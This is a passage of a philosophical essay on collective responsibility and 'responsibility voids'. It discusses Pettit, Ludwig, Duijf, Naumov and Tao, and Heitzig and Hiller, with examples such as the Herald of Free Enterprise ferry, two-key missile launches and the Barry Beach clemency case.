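Szigeti seems right about Ms Secondbest, because a surprising result isn't in itself a wrong. But his defence of the rule-makers goes too far. The theorem shows that every rule has some drawback, but it leaves open that some rules do more harm than others. No member of the production committee supported all three of its cuts, so a single vote on the whole package would have saved the workers. People who could have seen this and chose separate votes anyway can't excuse themselves by saying that no rule is perfect.

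### Pettit's warning

Pettit says that if we blame only individuals, cases like these leave a "deficit in the accounting books". He warns that if group agents are "freed from the burden of being held responsible", nobody will be responsible for some harms that groups plainly do. People would even have a reason to set up organisations in which no one knows or controls enough to be blamed.

One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the prosecution for manslaughter collapsed, largely because prosecutors couldn't attribute the crime to any one senior person.

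Pettit is right that letting groups off is dangerous, but blame can be useful without being fitting. His warning is a good reason to make a careless ferry company pay, but a court can do that without deciding that the company deserves blame. To show that blame is fitting, he still needs his other arguments, that a company is an agent and can control what it does.

### Members under pressure

A responsibility void can arise without a vote. Suppose a shipping company expects every ship to leave on time. A deckhand who delays a departure loses his job, as does an officer who backs him. The manager ashore knows the company will replace her if she relaxes the timetable. Everyone gives in, and a ship sinks. We excuse people who give in to a bad enough threat, so perhaps all of them have an excuse. But nobody threatened the company. The pressure came from its own rules and habits, so it can hardly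 claim the same excuse.

This only works if the pressure moved everyone. An officer who would have sailed early out of laziness can't use the timetable as an excuse. He is like Frankfurt's Jones3, whom the threat didn't move.

Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, rejects the idea that groups can be responsible when their members aren't, which he calls the "autonomy thesis". Since 2007 he has responded to the cases its defenders rely on, arguing that in some the members are at fault, and that in others the defenders mistake something that reduces blame for something that removes it.

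The *Herald* fits his first reply. The inquiry criticised a crewman who was asleep when he should have been closing the doors, the officer who should have checked, the captain, and managers who had dismissed requests for a warning light on the bridge. Prosecutors had trouble convicting anyone, but several people were to blame. The shipping company fits his other reply. Fear of losing a job makes the deckhand less blameworthy, but it isn't a full excuse when lives are at stake. Even the tenure committee may not be a void. Once the members had counted the votes, they could see that the result contradicted what they all believed, and they could have reopened the question.

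A believer in group responsibility can still appeal to mitigation. If pressure halves everyone's blame, there is no void, but each member bears less blame than someone who had sunk the ship alone and under no pressure. The autonomy thesis covers this weaker possibility too, since it allows that a group may be more responsible than any of its members.

### Must a group's blame reach its members?

Ludwig argues that any claim that a group is morally responsible must reduce to claims about the responsibility of its members, with nothing left over for the group. He calls this the factor model. His main reason, apart from doubting that groups are agents, is that blame should be able to change behaviour. A group changes only if its members do, so blaming the group is pointless if it implies nothing about what any member is morally required to do.

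This shows less than he wants. Blaming the group must give somebody a duty, but the duty needn't come from that person's own guilt. A manager who joins the ferry company after the disaster isn't to blame for it, but she still has to make sure that someone checks the doors. So a group's blame could have consequences for its members without being divided among them.

Ludwig argues that members of a group can each be fully responsible for what they do together. Many people assume instead that each member's share of responsibility matches her causal contribution. Ludwig tests this assumption with a gang of ten who beat a man to death, all intending to kill him. They land equal blows, and the blows of all ten are necessary to kill him. If responsibility matched contribution, each man would be responsible for a tenth of the death, and with a million attackers each would be responsible for almost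 nothing. Ludwig concludes that each of the ten is fully responsible, because two people who want the same man dead don't become less guilty by joining forces.

He finds two simple explanations of this inadequate. One is that we refuse to dilute blame because diluting it would give gangs a licence to murder. That would make it useful to hold each man fully responsible, but it wouldn't make him so. The other is that we can't divide the blame because we can't divide a death. But if ten thieves steal $100 million from a mint, we can divide the money, and it still seems wrong that recruiting more thieves would make each of them less guilty.

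Ludwig extends the argument to harms that people foresee but don't intend, and concludes that each member is as responsible as if he had been the only agent. This is convincing for the gang, because every man intended the whole death. It is much less convincing for climate change, one of his examples, where it would seem to make an ordinary driver as responsible as someone who had warmed the planet alone. The argument also hardly applies to Ms Borderline's committee, whose members all opposed what the committee did.

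### More care in company

Another individualist reply is that people owe more care when they act as part of a group than when they act alone. Suppose a typing error in a hospital's standing order triples the dose of a drug. The pharmacist who should have checked the order fell ill that morning. Nurses who change a dose without permission face severe penalties, and the phones are down, so they can't ask. Twelve nurses give the dose on the chart, and several patients die. Apart from the typist, nobody seems to have been careless by ordinary standards.

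On this view, ordinary standards are too low for a hospital. An organisation multiplies the effects of a single decision. A driver can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a spare part will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer who fits the part to a million cars should expect about one such failure. Organisations also split decisions up, so that nobody sees the whole, and their rules are applied in situations that their writers did not foresee. Members with enough knowledge and authority therefore have to make sure the rules work, as well as follow them. Whoever ran the pharmacy should have arranged for a second person to check orders, and whoever wrote the disciplinary rule should have given nurses a way to question a dose.

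This explains many apparent voids and helps us identify what to repair, but it can't explain all of them. If everyone had met the higher standard too, an individualist would have to call the deaths an accident. A believer in voids would have to explain how the hospital fell short although everyone in it did all we could ask.

The best candidate for such a case is probably a failure to make a reform that needs several people's consent. Suppose three department heads must all agree to change the checking system, and each reasonably believes that the other two will refuse. Perhaps none of them has to press for the change alone, though the hospital could have made it through its normal procedure. But asking the other two takes little effort, and a head who never asked is at fault for that. The hospital can be to blame without any of the heads being to blame only if asking was risky too, or if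 all three had good reason to think it pointless.

### Rivals and team-mates

In 2018 the philosopher Hein Duijf proposed tracing blame through the way people reasoned. Some situations, which he calls competitive, call for each person to reason as an individual. Others are cooperative and call for a kind of we-reasoning. (Because there can be several equally good joint results, Duijf has each person choose the act that is most likely to help bring one of them about. This works for a committee that needs any two votes out of three and doesn't mind whose they are.)

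Suppose the members of the tenure committee all reason as individuals, and tenure goes to a weak candidate. Duijf argues that if they were right to reason that way, they were rivals, and rivals lack the cohesion that a group needs to be responsible. The outcome may be a tragedy, but the group is not to blame for it. If they were wrong to reason that way, each of them is to blame. So a competitive setting does not produce a responsibility void, in which a group is to blame but none of its members is.

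The first half of this argument is doubtful. Members of a parliament are rivals, often rightly, but the parliament still passes laws and can act consistently on them for decades. If it passes a cruel law through a series of defensible manoeuvres, its members' rivalry doesn't obviously clear the parliament of blame.

Duijf does find room for voids in cooperative settings, because people who reason together can still make mistakes, including mistakes about the world. For example, Ann and Bob can give a candidate tenure only if both vote for it. His research is excellent, and Ann thinks so, but Bob doesn't, so they deadlock. Bob is to blame if he skimmed the file, but if he read it carefully and had good grounds for his opinion, perhaps neither of them is.

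Other mistakes are about what a partner will do, as with Ines and Omar at the two doors. In Duijf's football example, Clarice passes the ball left into space, Devin runs right, and their team loses. Each can ask the other "Why didn't you expect that?" with equal justification. An agreement would have prevented the void, and so would a shared habit, such as always going right, since a player who ignored it would then be at fault. Duijf concludes that we need group responsibility only where members had justified false beliefs.

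He assumes, though, that the group is responsible in these cases. If neither Clarice nor Devin did anything wrong, it is hard to see what the pair did wrong. Ann and Bob are a better example, because we might expect a deadlocked committee to go back to the file, but then Ann and Bob should have suggested it.

Duijf and Van De Putte proved that voids cannot arise under procedures that combine votes on several criteria monotonically, meaning that extra support on a criterion can never turn a yes into a no. Their definition of responsibility depends on whether a member made her best effort to avoid the outcome. The rule for Ms Borderline's tenure is monotonic, so a member who opposes her can vote no on every criterion without any risk of helping her. If he votes sincerely and she gets tenure, he could have done more to stop it. He is therefore responsible and there is no void, but only because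 he could have resisted the result by lying.

### Two keys

Only the US president can order the launch of nuclear missiles. With the Minuteman II, two officers then had to turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys were 12 feet apart so that one person couldn't turn both. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) use this procedure to define a responsibility gap precisely. They count a person as responsible for a result if, at some point on the way to it, that person had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite result, whatever anyone else did.

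The procedure can end in three ways:

| What happened | Who alone could have guaranteed the opposite? | Who together could have? |
|---|---|---|
| The president gives no order, and nothing is launched | Nobody | The president and both officers |
| The president gives the order, but at least one key stays still | Nobody | The two officers |
| Both officers turn their keys, and the missiles fly | The president, and each officer | Any of them, even alone |

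If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, since any one of them could have stopped the launch. But if the country is under nuclear attack and ought to strike back, and the president gives no order, nobody is responsible, not even the president. The president couldn't have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused, and neither officer could have guaranteed one. If the president does give the order and an officer refuses, again nobody is responsible, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch without the other. By the coalition test, the group could have done otherwise, so this is a void in the strict sense.

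The case is a void only because "strategy" is defined so strictly. Suppose one officer turns her key and the other doesn't turn his. By Braham and van Hees's test, he is responsible because he was a cause of the failure and could have avoided being one. Most people would agree, assuming that he ought to have obeyed. Under the strict test, he is not responsible, because his colleague might have refused to turn her key, even though she did turn it.

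Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a yes-or-no procedure leaves no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that every possible course of events reaches a point at which one person can guarantee a yes and can also guarantee a no, though it needn't be the same person each time.

One of their examples is a dean who can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote. No committee member can guarantee either answer alone, but the dean could have guaranteed either one at the start, so she is responsible whatever the committee does. By contrast, in a two-member Senate where the vice president breaks ties, nobody is responsible when the senators agree, because neither could have secured the opposite result alone. When they disagree, the vice president can settle the matter either way and is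 responsible for the result.

It is easy to see that an elected dictatorship leaves no gap. The proof in the other direction goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a procedure leaves no gap, but on some route through it nobody ever has the power to guarantee both answers.
2. Somebody on that route must be able to guarantee one answer, or nobody would be responsible at its end. Take the earliest point at which anyone can, and say that Ruth can guarantee a no.
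3. She can't guarantee a yes at that point, by assumption. Nobody else can either, because Ruth could block them.
4. Let Ruth now play safe for a no. Since she couldn't guarantee a yes, there is always some way for events to continue in which she never gains that power.
5. The procedure then ends in a no, and at no point could anyone have guaranteed a yes. So nobody is responsible for the no, which contradicts the assumption that there was no gap.

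The result depends on having only two options. With three, a procedure doesn't need a dictator. If one person may strike out any one of three candidates before a lottery picks from the other two, that person could have blocked whichever candidate wins but can't guarantee that any particular candidate wins.

Whether a procedure leaves a gap also depends on what people know. When some people can't see everything, Naumov and Tao hold someone responsible only if they knew how to secure the other result, as with the driver and the truck. A procedure then leaves no gap if it always reaches someone who knows how to secure either answer. Some procedures without a gap don't meet this condition, but they must all at least reach someone who knows how to secure one answer and can secure the other, perhaps without knowing how.

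Braham and van Hees proved a related theorem using a different definition of responsibility. For a large class of procedures, a group can avoid both voids and dictators only if responsibility fragments, so that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. On Ms Borderline's committee, one person might be responsible for the verdict on her research and another for the verdict on her teaching, with nobody responsible for both.

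It doesn't follow that we should want procedures without gaps. Requiring two keys stops any one person from launching missiles, because no one can guarantee a launch alone. This also creates the gap when nothing happens, but the protection seems worth it. For committees with less at stake, the theorem is mostly a reason to doubt that being able to guarantee the opposite alone is all there is to individual responsibility.

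### A prisoner in Montana

Vera's power to save the man under the girder depended on whether Anton had already started to lift, and the order of moves matters in institutions too. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* illustrates this with the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. Thirty years later, amid public doubts about the conviction, his lawyer applied for clemency. The governor could grant or refuse it only after a state board had recommended it.

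Suppose we ask, as with the missiles, who alone could have guaranteed the opposite result. The second column below gives the actual order, and the third reverses it:

| What happens | Board decides first | Governor decides first |
|---|---|---|
| The one who goes first refuses, and Beach stays in prison | Nobody | Nobody |
| The first agrees, the other refuses, and Beach stays in prison | The governor | The board |
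| Both agree, and Beach goes free | Both | Both |

Beach needed the same two signatures, whichever came first. But once the first person has agreed, the second can settle the matter alone and is responsible for refusing. The first person can always say that the second might have refused anyway.

That excuse sounds weak when the board turns Beach down at once, so the paper adds another kind of responsibility to cover this case. Someone is responsible for *seeing to* a result if they had the power to secure it throughout and took the step that removed the last chance of any other result. A board that goes first and refuses meets this condition. In a procedure with two people, no element of chance and no hidden moves, at least one person is always responsible for the result in one of the two ways, because if one of them can't guarantee a result, the other can guarantee its opposite.

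Adding a third party can reopen the gap. In December 2014, legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency whatever the board decided. Suppose they had rejected it, and the board had then refused Beach. No one could have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have refused it under either law. The board also could not have guaranteed from the outset that he would stay in prison, because the legislature could have passed the bill and taken away the board's power to block clemency. So nobody is responsible, in either sense, for his staying in prison.

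But the legislature would have been responsible for the gap itself. If it had passed the bill, the governor would have had sole control, and somebody would have been responsible whatever happened. The board would have been responsible for the gap too, since it could have closed it by recommending clemency. There can also be a gap about who is responsible for a gap, and so on, but the series has to end. In a procedure with five possible endings, like this one, it ends by the fourth step at the latest. (In the event the state House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.)

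This gives individualists a partial answer to Pettit. If people set up an organisation so that nobody can be blamed for what it does, we can blame them for that, just as we can blame Held's subway passengers for not organising. But people who could have closed a gap aren't always at fault for leaving it open. They may have had a good reason, as the designers of the two keys did, or not known that the gap was there.

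### When the members get more than the group

The tests so far give only a yes or a no. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, try to measure responsibility on a scale of probability, with climate change in mind. They count any set of people as a group, and they refuse to let anyone plead that others would probably have acted badly. Among their measures are these:

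- **Worst case:** how much did these people's choices raise the lowest probability of harm that they could have guaranteed, whatever others did?
- **Risk:** how much could their choices have raised the probability of harm, in the situation where those choices mattered most?

Suppose Ida, Jon and Lena vote on a harmful proposal, which passes if at least two support it. Heitzig and Hiller's formulas for majority voting give these results when only Ida votes for it, so that it fails, and when all three do:

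| Whose responsibility? | Worst case, only Ida in favour | Worst case, all in favour | Risk, only Ida in favour | Risk, all in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ida and Jon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When all three vote for the proposal, the worst-case measure produces a void. Each voter scores 0, since the other two could have passed it anyway, but every pair scores 1. Heitzig and Hiller don't find this a serious problem, as long as some group is responsible. Ludwig would find it serious, with reason, because each assassin could use the same excuse to escape blame by pointing to the other. The excuse fails under the risk measure, where each voter scores 1 because none of them knew that their vote wouldn't decide the matter.

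The odder result is in the columns where only Ida votes for the proposal. On the risk measure, Ida scores 1 and the group of three scores 0, so a group can be less responsible than one of its members. On the worst-case measure, Ida and Jon score 1 as a pair, but adding Lena lowers the score to 0. Jon and Lena's votes made Ida's harmless, so the three votes together left no risk of harm.

When there are more than two options, the risk measure gives every small group full responsibility however it votes, because any vote might turn out to help the harmful option. Heitzig and Hiller's last measure corrects this by subtracting the smallest risk the voters could have run. But it still gives Ida more responsibility than the group, and it again allows voids.

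Ida's score looks like a paradox only if we read it as responsibility for an outcome. The proposal failed, so she is not responsible for any harm. But she risked causing harm, and she had no way of knowing that Jon and Lena would prevent it. Similarly, if a man fires at a stranger and his friend knocks the gun aside, we blame the man for shooting, but we don't blame the two of them together for a death that didn't happen.
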